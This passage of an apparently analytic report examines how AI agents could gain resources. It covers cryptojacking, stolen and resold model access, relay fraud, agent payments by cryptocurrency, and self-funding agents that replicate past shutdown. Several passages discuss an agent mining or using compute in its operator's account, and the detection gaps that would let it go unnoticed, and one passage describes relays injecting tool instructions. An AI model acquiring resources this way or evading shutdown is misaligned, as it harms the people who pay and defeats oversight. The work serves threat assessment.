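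The ratios are much worse at predicting what a thief can gain. A thief who pays for none of the computing cares about the total proceeds and the effort involved. At TeamTNT's rate, Parks would have made about $66,000 from the computing behind his $3.5 million bill. That would still have been good pay for the ten days he said he spent setting up his mining script. TeamTNT reportedly took over more than 10,000 machines, and $8,100 divided among 10,000 comes to 81 cents per machine. The missing wallets do affect this figure, and the real one could be several times higher. But a thief who earns about a dollar per machine needs a great many machines.

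A poor rate also makes mining easier to notice. To make $1,000 at TeamTNT's rate, a thief has to add $53,000 to the victim's bill. If the victim gets an alert after $500 of unexpected spending and shuts the servers down immediately, the thief has made less than $10.

### Mining in visitors' browsers

In 2017 and 2018 many people tried to mine cryptocurrency without paying for cloud computing. A service called Coinhive offered a short program that website owners could add to their pages to mine Monero on visitors' computers while the page was open. Some owners used it openly as an alternative to advertising. Others didn't tell their visitors, and hackers added it to other people's websites. Musch and colleagues found an active miner on about one in 500 of the million most popular websites.

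Most of these miners made very little. Musch and colleagues used each site's traffic and a typical computer's hashrate to estimate that sites made an average of $5.80 a day, with the ten most profitable making between $119 and $340. Eskandari and colleagues reported actual earnings from a company that ran Coinhive on more than 11,000 unused web addresses. The company made $7.69 over about three months from 105,580 visits lasting an average of 24 seconds.

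The two results are closer when measured per hour of visitors' time. The company's visitors spent about 700 hours on its pages, so it earned roughly a cent per hour. The estimates by Musch and colleagues work out at a little under half a cent per hour, after Monero's price had fallen. The totals differ more because a popular streaming site could collect thousands of visitor-hours a day, while an unused address collected almost none.

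To measure what visitors lost, Saad and colleagues ran a miner on a Windows laptop for 85 minutes. It earned about 0.06 cents and used about 0.45 cents of electricity, seven times as much. At that rate, the laptop would have needed about 52 years to mine one Monero coin, then worth $200. Someone who mines on visitors' computers doesn't pay for the electricity, so the poor rate matters to them only because each visitor brings in so little.

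### How common it is, and how owners notice

In 2022 Lang called mining the most common outcome of the cloud break-ins that Sysdig saw. Recent evidence is thinner, though Google Cloud's report on late 2025 shows that criminals still install miners. Mandiant rarely saw hijacked computing power in its cases, but a company that finds a miner on one server probably deletes it and disputes the bill without calling in a firm like Mandiant. Neither source estimates the share of cloud accounts affected.

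Owners can notice mining from processor usage as well as from the bill. A miner earns nothing while the processor is idle, so it tends to run all day at a steady load. Saad and colleagues found that web pages with a miner used 10 to 20 times as much processing power as the same pages without it. Running the miner more slowly makes it less obvious but reduces revenue proportionally.

Mining has a more specific pattern on GPUs. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), Basu recorded chips mining Pearl at 95% to 100% of their computing capacity but less than 30% of their memory bandwidth. Running a large language model usually takes much more memory bandwidth, so a provider can suspect mining without examining the customer's programs. The same test would not flag someone who used the chips without permission to run an AI model, because many paying customers also run AI models.

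An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the Parks case, the providers noticed strange usage and growing unpaid balances, but when they asked Parks about them, Parks put them off. If a thief is using someone else's account, or an agent is mining in its operator's account, the alert goes to the account's owner, who has good reason to stop the mining.

### What the same chips earn by running AI models

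Since the AI boom, rental prices give a rough idea of what a GPU's time is worth for running or training AI models, and mining most coins earns far less. MiningBoard's *Nvidia H200* lists mining revenue of $0.37 a day for the H200, a data-center chip, with the best conventional coin it covers. An owner who rents out the same chip for AI work receives $87.29 a day after the marketplace's fee.

Figures for the older H100 show a similar gap. Mining with one earned an average of about $2 a day after electricity over a year, according to *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3*, a page from the mining company Kryptex. In October 2026 renters were paying $2.74 an hour for one, or about $66 a day, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour. Kryptex's page is undated, so the two periods may not match, but no plausible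 change in electricity prices would close the gap.

Pearl was an exception. At least for a few weeks, people could rent computing power and mine it at a profit, which they could not do with Monero on an Amazon server. Pearl was new, so few machines were competing for its coins, and its price was rising. Basu estimated that someone who rented an H100 at the lowest price on one marketplace, about $1.50 an hour, could mine $1.63 worth of Pearl in that hour, a profit of 9%. The return on an RTX 3060 Ti, an old gaming card that rented for 10 cents an hour, was 67%.

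Few people could rent at the lowest price, however. The median asking price for an H100 on the same marketplace was $4.18 an hour, based on only ten offers, and at that price mining returned about 39 cents per dollar spent. Basu's own trial did worse than the estimates, which had put the RTX 3090 almost exactly at break-even. About eight hours of mining on several rented 3090s cost around $5.70 and earned 1.25 coins, worth 95 cents. Mining pools often pay newcomers less at first, which may explain part of the shortfall.

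The profits also attracted more miners, which drove profits down. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), most miners were using rented cloud GPUs. As more joined, the estimated revenue of an RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card, fell from $33.80 to $17.19 a day. MiningBoard's later figure is $6.91. Basu reports that rents rose at the same time, by 38% in two weeks for budget GPUs and about 15% for data-center chips, which fewer people used to mine Pearl. By June the whole network was earning an estimated $1.63 million a day at a cost of $1.54 million, leaving the average miner very little profit.

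Pearl's price was another risk for miners. It rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61 between May 22 and May 31. The coin traded only on minor exchanges, which Tom's Hardware describes as having few buyers and sellers. A miner with a large amount of Pearl might not have been able to sell it at the quoted price, the same problem that Menger's silk merchant had.

| Chip | Mining, per day | Renting for AI work, per day | Mining as a share of rental | Source |
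|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $0.37 (conventional coin, before electricity) | $87.29 | 0.4% | MiningBoard, undated |
| H100 | $39 (Pearl at $0.76) | $100 (median asking price) | 39% | Basu, May and June 2026 |
| RTX 5090 | $5.71 (Pearl at $0.56, after electricity) | $12.39 | 46% | MiningBoard, undated |
| RTX 4090 | $4.08 (Pearl at $0.56, after electricity) | $5.61 | 73% | MiningBoard, undated |

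Mining compares worst with other uses on the chips that are best at running large models, and rental prices for those chips have been rising. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median advertised price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, was priced at $9.52 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis) attributes a 40% rise in H100 rental prices mainly to demand for running AI models, including coding agents.

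Professional miners have responded to the same prices. VanEck's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue* reports that Core Scientific, then the fourth-largest Bitcoin miner, signed a 12-year contract in June 2024 to provide 200 megawatts of infrastructure to the AI cloud company CoreWeave, for a projected $3.5 billion. Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot run AI models, so Core Scientific offered its sites and their electricity supply.

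A thief might not be able to collect these rents, because tenants would want a reliable machine and someone to contact when it fails. An agent that can use the chip itself doesn't need a tenant, and each hour on an H100 is worth $2.74 to it at October's price, compared with a few cents from conventional mining. The advantage is smaller on the kind of server that TeamTNT took over, which has no GPU and so runs large models slowly or not at all. Such a server can still host a website, store files or run the agent's other software.

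## Using and reselling access to AI models

A program on a server without a GPU can still use a large model by sending requests to the provider's machines and paying with API credits. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to programmer Simon Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026). At these prices, $100 of credit covers 12.5 million tokens read or 2.5 million written.

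Agents usually read far more than they write, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the agent's software typically resends the task's history at every step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes 100 steps and the history averages 50,000 tokens. The model reads 5 million tokens, which costs $40. Providers give a large discount on text that the same account has just sent. GPT-6.2 Astra's discounted price is $0.40 per million tokens, which would reduce the $40 to about $2.

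Providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. A prepaid balance limits total spending, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) describe such an option, which charges the customer's card whenever the balance falls to a chosen level. Someone who steals a key to an account with automatic top-ups can spend more than the balance.

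OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) prohibit any transfer, sale, gift or trade of API credits, and OpenAI may cancel the credits or suspend the account of anyone who tries. Anthropic's terms also forbid transfers and sales. At both companies, credits have no cash value and normally expire after a year. Resellers get around the ban on sales by keeping the credits and selling the use of their account. The customer sends a request to the reseller, who forwards it to the provider using their own API key and passes back the answer.

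Many agents run on models accessed through an API, so they can spend credits directly on more steps, a stronger model or several helpers working at once. Reselling the access brings in much less than its full value, and the agent's operator could lose the whole account.

### From stolen keys to a marketplace

In May 2024, Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for an attack in which intruders stole cloud credentials and tried to use the AI models available through the victim's account (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking*). The intruders' software could check credentials against ten AI services. It also referred to a program that pools many accounts behind one address, letting customers use the keys without seeing them. Sysdig took this as a sign that the intruders meant to sell access.

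*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that resold access to AI models. Decoy servers run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Bots searched the internet for AI systems that their owners had left open, other machines tested what those systems could do, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers. The marketplace charged 40% to 60% less than the official price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

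The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so their number doesn't measure how many real systems the group used or how much access it sold. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate campaign, aimed at companies' internal systems. The bots' link to the marketplace is also less certain than the testing's. Tests usually followed the bots' searches by two to eight hours, but Cohen and Fogel say the group may have been reading public scan results instead of running its own search.

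Morin (2026), in a Sysdig article also titled *LLMjacking*, calls the practice "the new cryptomining" and argues that buyers no longer need technical skill. Her evidence for the marketplace is the campaign Pillar reported, so the two articles are not independent sources on it.

Reselling stolen model access compares well with mining cryptocurrency. By Pillar's figures, a reseller charges 40 to 60 cents for model use that costs the victim a dollar. Parks mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency per dollar of computing, and TeamTNT mined less than two cents. But a reseller, unlike a miner, has to find customers, keep the service running and deal with complaints. Pillar reports prices but not the number of sales, so nobody outside the business can say how much of the stolen access was sold.

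### What victims have lost

News stories and security companies often repeat that LLMjacking can cost a victim $46,000 a day. Sysdig calculated that figure in 2024 for the worst case with Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time:

500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 per day

The 500,000 tokens were the initial quota in each of the cloud provider's regions. The price is the midpoint between Claude 2's reading price ($0.008) and its writing price ($0.024). The sum is therefore the cost if the thief reads and writes equal amounts and uses the full quota in four regions every minute of the day. If nearly all the tokens were for reading, the cost would be about $23,000 a day. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised its estimate of the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus, CyberInsider reported.

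Real losses have since reached that range. A developer on a three-person team in Mexico wrote on Reddit that someone had used the team's key to Google's Gemini models for two days in February 2026. The team normally paid $180 a month and now owed about $82,000, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google had reportedly not offered to reduce the bill.

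METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a more detailed account of a theft of its credits. In March 2026 an attacker took a key from a researcher's server, which a software fault had left open to the internet, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, an average of $29,000 a day. METR lost no money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

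The free credits were also one reason METR didn't notice, since no unexpected bill arrived. That kind of key also couldn't have a spending limit. METR's staff often run very large experiments, so they were accustomed to heavy use and to error messages about exceeding limits. METR's internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. In May METR faced a second group of attackers, who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models.

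*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports the largest measured losses, drawing on Mandiant's work for victims. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transportation companies. In another article called *LLMjacking* (2026), the security engineer Marc David writes that some bills reached $1 million before the victim cut off access. Given the kind of client Mandiant has, these are probably among the worst cases and a poor guide to typical losses.

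### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A reseller who forwards requests can send them to a cheaper model and keep the difference. The customer sees only an answer and a model name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell access to well-known models on their own credentials, get around the providers' regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. The study excluded companies that publicly document their arrangements.

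To find the services, Zhang and colleagues first examined the 2,113 papers with published code from two large AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which sent requests to a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, which led them to new addresses, and continued until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up the results.

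The study tested three popular services in depth, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 service-model combinations. Its main method, fingerprinting, compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models to find the closest match. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. One of the two charged the full official price for GPT-5.

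Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted models. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so the 11 mismatches found are far too many to be chance. Six of the 11 were clear downgrades. Four others are not obviously cheating, because the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller gains nothing from that unless it is also overcharging.

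A service can also sell the advertised model but deliver worse performance. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through the three shadow APIs, even though its fingerprint matched at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning, which would save them money because the provider charges for reasoning tokens too. They could not confirm this from outside the services.

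Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models from more sellers. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 forwarding services, often called relays, and compared the answers with official ones. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had switched between passing and failing.

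The two studies disagree about whether price indicates quality. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship and concluded that price cannot serve "as even a weak proxy" for getting the right model. That conclusion is too strong, because an analysis of 24 combinations from three sellers could easily miss a moderate effect. Wu and colleagues found a large difference between the cheap and expensive groups, but there is about a 7% chance of seeing a difference that large if price had no effect. A low price is probably a warning sign, but a high price is only weak evidence that the buyer will get the right model.

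Relays can also overcharge by exaggerating how much the customer used. For identical requests, five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. On a request of 1,000 tokens, even the smallest surplus multiplies the input charge by 5.2, enough to cancel an 80% discount. Wu and colleagues could see the account balance at six relays, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported, including the extra tokens at one of them. The extra tokens don't prove fraud, because they might be instructions that the relay adds to each request, but the customer still pays for them.

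Buyers who can use the official API can test a relay by comparing its answers with the official ones. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where even similar models tend to differ. In its tests, the method detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved a seller money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. But someone who uses a relay because the provider doesn't serve their country has no official answers to compare with.

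### Discounts and distrust

Zhang and colleagues compare this trade to a "market for lemons", economists' term for a market in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the sellers supply the real model and half supply one worth a tenth as much. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most 55 cents per dollar of advertised use, because that is the average value they can expect. If one seller in five also disappears with the customer's deposit, the figure drops to 44 cents. An honest seller who pays 70 cents for the access loses money at that price. As honest sellers leave, average quality falls and the price drops again.

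Thieves can keep selling in such a market because stolen access costs them almost nothing, but they have to accept the same low price as sellers of fakes. An agent with spare credits would also struggle to convince buyers that its access was genuine.

Published prices are low enough to fit this account.

| What is for sale | Price per $1 of use at official rates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Access sold by the Operation Bizarre Bazaar marketplace | 40 to 60 cents | Cohen and Fogel |
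| Access advertised on criminal forums, some of it from free credits | 10 to 30 cents | Okta |
| Access through Chinese relays | 10 to 30 cents | Qian |
| One package on a Chinese price-comparison site | about 2 cents | Lenhard |

The Chinese figures come from Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, and from an investigation that Matt Lenhard published in July 2026. According to the extracts in skybrian-links' *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, Lenhard found a package advertised as $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, roughly $60. (His figure of 0.13 is evidently the number of yuan per dollar of credit. He gives it as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which would be much more expensive than buying from Anthropic.) A buyer would have had good reason to doubt that the package contained what it promised.

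The market was more developed than Lenhard expected, with price-comparison sites and referral commissions. The ten busiest relays he tracked received a combined 3.6 million visits a month. One directory of relays held a daily lottery for API keys, using the same cryptographic method that gambling sites use to prove a draw is fair. According to Willison (2026), Lenhard's main source was a Chinese-language forum thread, so his account depends heavily on what participants chose to tell each other.

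Distrust is only one reason for the discounts. Many sellers also get their access cheaply, and neither Qian nor Lenhard separates the two effects.

### Stolen access and forbidden resale

Access sold at a large discount isn't necessarily stolen. Qian describes sellers who buy a $200 monthly subscription and divide it among several customers. Because the price is flat, a heavy user can get far more from the subscription than $200 would buy at metered rates. Others sell quota that its owner isn't using, or use discounts for companies and universities. These sellers have paid for their access, and reselling it is mainly a breach of the provider's terms. In China, it usually also violates the requirement that AI services register with the government, though Qian writes that small services rarely get into trouble.

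Other sellers use stolen keys or pay with stolen cards. Lenhard also lists people who cancel their card payments after using the credits, and people who send their customers' requests through other companies' customer-service chatbots. David reports that Google believes one service offering unlimited use for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys. Qian found no reliable way to estimate the stolen share of the market, and thinks the two trades probably share some people and equipment.

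The difference mainly affects who pays. The provider bears the cost of the extra use when a seller divides a subscription, but a stolen key's owner gets the bill when a seller uses it, as happened to the three developers in Mexico. Customers often can't tell which kind of seller they are dealing with.

Some sellers may also make money from their customers' data. A relay can keep a copy of every request and answer, and records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit this way and sell access cheaply to attract customers. She could not verify how common this is. If the developers are right, customers are giving up data as well as money, and the prices in the table understate what access is worth to them.

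### What limits the conversion

Canceling a stolen key stops its use immediately and leaves the thief with nothing to sell, because nobody can store model use for later. Mined coins, by contrast, stay in the thief's wallet after the owner shuts down the server. Cancellation affects organized resellers less, because relays spread requests over many accounts and replace those that the provider bans. According to Qian, a new relay can be running within hours. However, constantly switching accounts loses the discount on text that an account has recently sent, so customers pay full price for that text.

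Monitoring works only if someone recognizes the extra use. Use of the Mexican team's key was hundreds of times higher than normal, yet it continued for two days. The extra use at METR continued for three weeks because heavy use was normal there. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. Willison wants providers to offer strict caps that stop a program as soon as its spending reaches a limit its owner has set. A $500 cap would have prevented more than 99% of the Mexican team's loss, but it could also have shut down the team's product during a busy week.

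Regional restrictions limit who can buy directly, which creates much of the demand for resale. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers Zhang and colleagues examined worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services. Anthropic tightened its restrictions in September 2025 to cover foreign companies with majority Chinese ownership, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian argues that each new check has produced a business in getting around it, including one that pays people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. The checks still help providers by raising resellers' costs. But when a customer goes through a relay, the provider sees the relay's account and address instead of the customer's, so banning that account does little to stop the customer.

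An agent that buys model access from a relay risks more than overpaying, because the relay can read and change everything that passes through it, including instructions for the agent's software to use particular tools. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary programming and setup requests. But in the first round of tests, four relays returned instructions to use a tool when the request had explicitly forbidden it. The researchers didn't carry out those instructions, but an agent's software might have.

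## Spending cryptocurrency on compute and services

An agent needs a way to pay for model access, whether it buys from a relay or from the provider. Cryptocurrency is the only widely used money a program can hold without a company agreeing to open an account.

A cryptocurrency wallet is software that stores a private key, a large secret number. The wallet derives a public address from the key, and anyone can send coins to that address. To move the coins, the holder signs an instruction with the key. The network's computers check the signature and the balance, but not the sender's identity. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second and receive coins right away.

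Banks and card networks, by contrast, deal only with people and registered businesses. Someone could set up a company for an agent, but Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that the company would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

An AI agent can control coins but cannot legally own them, so the coins in its wallet belong to some person or company. In practice, anyone with a copy of the key can spend them, and that usually includes whoever set up the wallet or runs the machine that stores it. Many operators use a wallet company that keeps the keys, tops up its customers' agents from a central fund, and can stop an agent's payments.

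### Fees and price swings

Every transfer on a public network costs a fee. In August 2026, fees on Base, a network built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, were roughly a tenth of a cent, or about a fifth of the median payment of 0.6 cents, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). In the payment system that most agents use, an intermediary covers this fee, so the buyer loses almost nothing. By Xu's figures, a card processor charges a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, which is more than ten times the price of a three-cent purchase.

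Changes in a coin's price can cost far more than fees. Ether's price ranged from $1,736 to $4,349 between September 2025 and June 2026, according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). One coin therefore bought two and a half times as much computing at the highest price as at the lowest. Stablecoins avoid most of this risk, which may be why agents' payment systems use little else. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the money in the largest such system was in one stablecoin, USDC.

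Someone who spends stablecoins with a seller who accepts them gets close to full value, while most people who mine coins with rented computing power do not.

### Tracing and freezing

Anyone can follow coins from one address to the next on a public ledger, even years later. The ledger contains no names, but most large economies legally require exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, to identify their customers. Investigators who trace coins to an exchange can ask it whose account received them.

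An agent that spends its coins directly may never deal with an exchange, but the seller probably will, because rent and wages are usually due in ordinary money. The seller therefore has some reason to care where the coins came from.

A further risk of stablecoins is that the issuer can block any address from moving them, much as a bank freezes an account. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody has that power over them. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, freezes addresses at the request of law enforcement, often before any court case begins. Tether also freezes addresses when the US government has sanctioned the owner, or based on its own analysis of suspicious transfers.

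In April 2026, Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses in coordination with US authorities. It said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion to date, across more than 2,300 cases. *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (채, 2026) reports that the total had passed $7 billion by November. The April figures average about $1.9 million per case. A few very large cases probably raise that average, but investigators have little reason to pursue an agent with $50.

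The largest test of these powers came on October 29, 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and moved most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Reuters gives a higher figure for Tether, nearly $1.57 billion. Added to Circle's $823 million, that agrees with the combined $2.4 billion that TRM Labs' Ari Redbord gave for roughly the first hour, in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

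The hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. Condon (2026), in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, reports that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers and said they were converting the stolen funds mainly into ether. The FBI asked exchanges to block transactions linked to various addresses. Redbord told Condon that investigators could follow the money in real time, though he expected the laundering to last for months.

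Even in the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record, the first freeze of funds took 37 minutes, whereas an agent can buy an answer from an AI model in about a second.

### Payment systems for agents

In 1997 the engineers who wrote the web's technical rules reserved an error code, 402 "Payment Required", for when people would pay for individual pages. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that card fees made such small payments uneconomic, and websites turned to advertising. In May 2025 Coinbase revived the code as the basis of x402, now the most widely used payment system for agents.

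An x402 purchase starts when an agent asks a server for something, such as a search result. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's software signs a payment for that amount and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the ledger and covers the network fee. The server then delivers the result.

Whoever controls the wallet's key authorizes the payment, and this is usually the agent's own software. Hodge notes that no human approves each purchase, so there is no step at which someone could confirm a payment or hold it for review. The ledger records the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not what the agent bought, whether the seller delivered it or whether an AI was involved. People can declare in a public registry that an address belongs to an agent, but most don't, and the declarations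 are unverified.

Each signature normally covers a fixed amount, so a seller cannot take more than the agent's software authorized, but this does not limit how many payments the software signs. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days, at roughly 0.7 cents a time. That adds up to more than $90,000, although no single payment would trigger an alert for large transactions. The simplest limit is the wallet's balance, since an operator who puts in $20 can lose only $20.

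Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. In the version Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate" to approve a particular purchase at a particular price, or to set conditions, such as a maximum price, within which the agent can shop. The mandate serves as evidence if someone disputes the purchase. Visa groups AP2 with systems that build on the card networks' existing checks against fraud.

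Neither system settles who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious instruction redirects its spending. Visa lists the user, the platform running the agent, the model's developer and the merchant as candidates, and thinks the law may not yet give a clear answer. Card refunds also depend on the customer identifying a specific order, which is difficult after thousands of purchases in an hour. Some merchants on Base use an escrow contract that allows refunds. Bitquery counted 168,413 completed payments and 70 refunds through the contract in August 2026.

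### How much agents actually buy

Published totals for x402 range from thousands of dollars to billions because analysts count different things. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 in payments that used the same kind of signature as x402, but 88% of that went through one contract that moves stablecoins between networks and is unrelated to agents.

To find real purchases, Ling and colleagues identified 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and checked who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money. In 21% of the payments, the payer paid themselves or the money moved in a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets.

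One operator funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own address, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the original source. This cost the operator $6,917. Operators have a reason to do this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and the facilitator pays the network fees. Activity fell sharply on January 1, 2026, the day the largest facilitator began charging for each payment. But some of the large groups were winding down at about the same time, so the charge may not be the only cause.

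The value of the real purchases is very uncertain. Ling and colleagues could not show that the remaining $20.3 million was fictitious, but they could trace only $187,861 of it from apparently independent buyers to services in the main public catalog. Some of the linked groups may be wallet companies with real customers, and some real sellers don't advertise in the catalog. Visa and the data company Artemis removed suspected fake and test payments and arrived at $15.0 million across all networks up to April 2026. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that they later raised this to $19 million, about 90% of it from roughly 4,000 wallets.

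Any programmer can write a script that pays through x402, so a real purchase need not involve an AI agent. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments since May 2025 on three networks and removed about half as unlikely to be commerce. He applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The looser test counted wallets whose payments were small and varied in amount. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months, and the wallet either to appear in an agent registry or to pay more than one seller. Hodge attributed 7.5% of the money to agents under the looser test and 0.6% under the stricter one, or about $1.9 million and $154,000 over 16 months. He acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that do one job and keep paying one seller the same price.

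Model use is the largest category of purchase, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarizes a report by the analysis company Chainalysis. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, mentions other developer services, including extracting text from web pages for a cent per query. The sellers also accept cards, but x402 lets a customer try a service once without subscribing.

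The catalog greatly overstates how much is on sale. In June 2026 it listed 25,163 items on Base, but these led to only 811 different payment addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, and 474 still returned a payment request.

### Agents that pay for their own running

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu and colleagues argue that agents may soon earn enough to keep themselves running without a human sponsor. The paper describes four levels of independence. At the first, an agent uses tools but depends on its operator's accounts and money. At the second, it controls its own funds and earns at least as much as it spends, but shutting down its host still stops it. At the third, it can start copies of itself elsewhere faster than others shut them down. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods as prices and platform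 rules change.

The paper's main evidence is that most of the pieces already exist, including wallets, paid online work and services that accept cryptocurrency, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet combined them into a fully independent agent. One reason it gives is that the best agent it cites completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the same test, so that obstacle has shrunk considerably. But the test doesn't measure whether an agent can find clients and get paid, and its score doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent.

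Public experiments are weak evidence for self-funding. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's LinkedIn report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They give no running costs and do not say how much the developer helped. For comparison, they mention a 2026 model that its developer said cost about one dollar an hour to run under some configurations. Running that model all week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the blog's income for everything else.

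Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became much richer, largely because people were enthusiastic about it. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and most of its later wealth was in meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mainly on their popularity online. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. Qu and colleagues write that most such agents rely on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which a platform could cut off by changing its policy. These examples don't show that an agent can cover its costs by doing useful work.

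Selling services through x402 doesn't look much more promising. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery, enough to run the one-dollar-an-hour model for two and a half hours. Fewer than 6% of the sellers that received a payment in July received one in August. Among the small group with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading a month later. An agent would need to join that group, and some of its members may be operators paying themselves.

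Qu and colleagues answer the objection that running costs are too high by arguing that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time, and that costs are falling. This is reasonable, though cheaper models also help an agent's competitors, who may lower their prices. They answer the objection that cloud companies and governments can shut independent agents down by arguing that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so controls will make these agents rarer without eliminating them.

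They add that even a few such agents could do serious damage, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one person's control) did. But botnets survived partly because they ran on other people's machines without paying for them. That makes them a better precedent for agents that steal computing power than for agents that buy it, since an agent that pays for each new copy has to earn more as it spreads.

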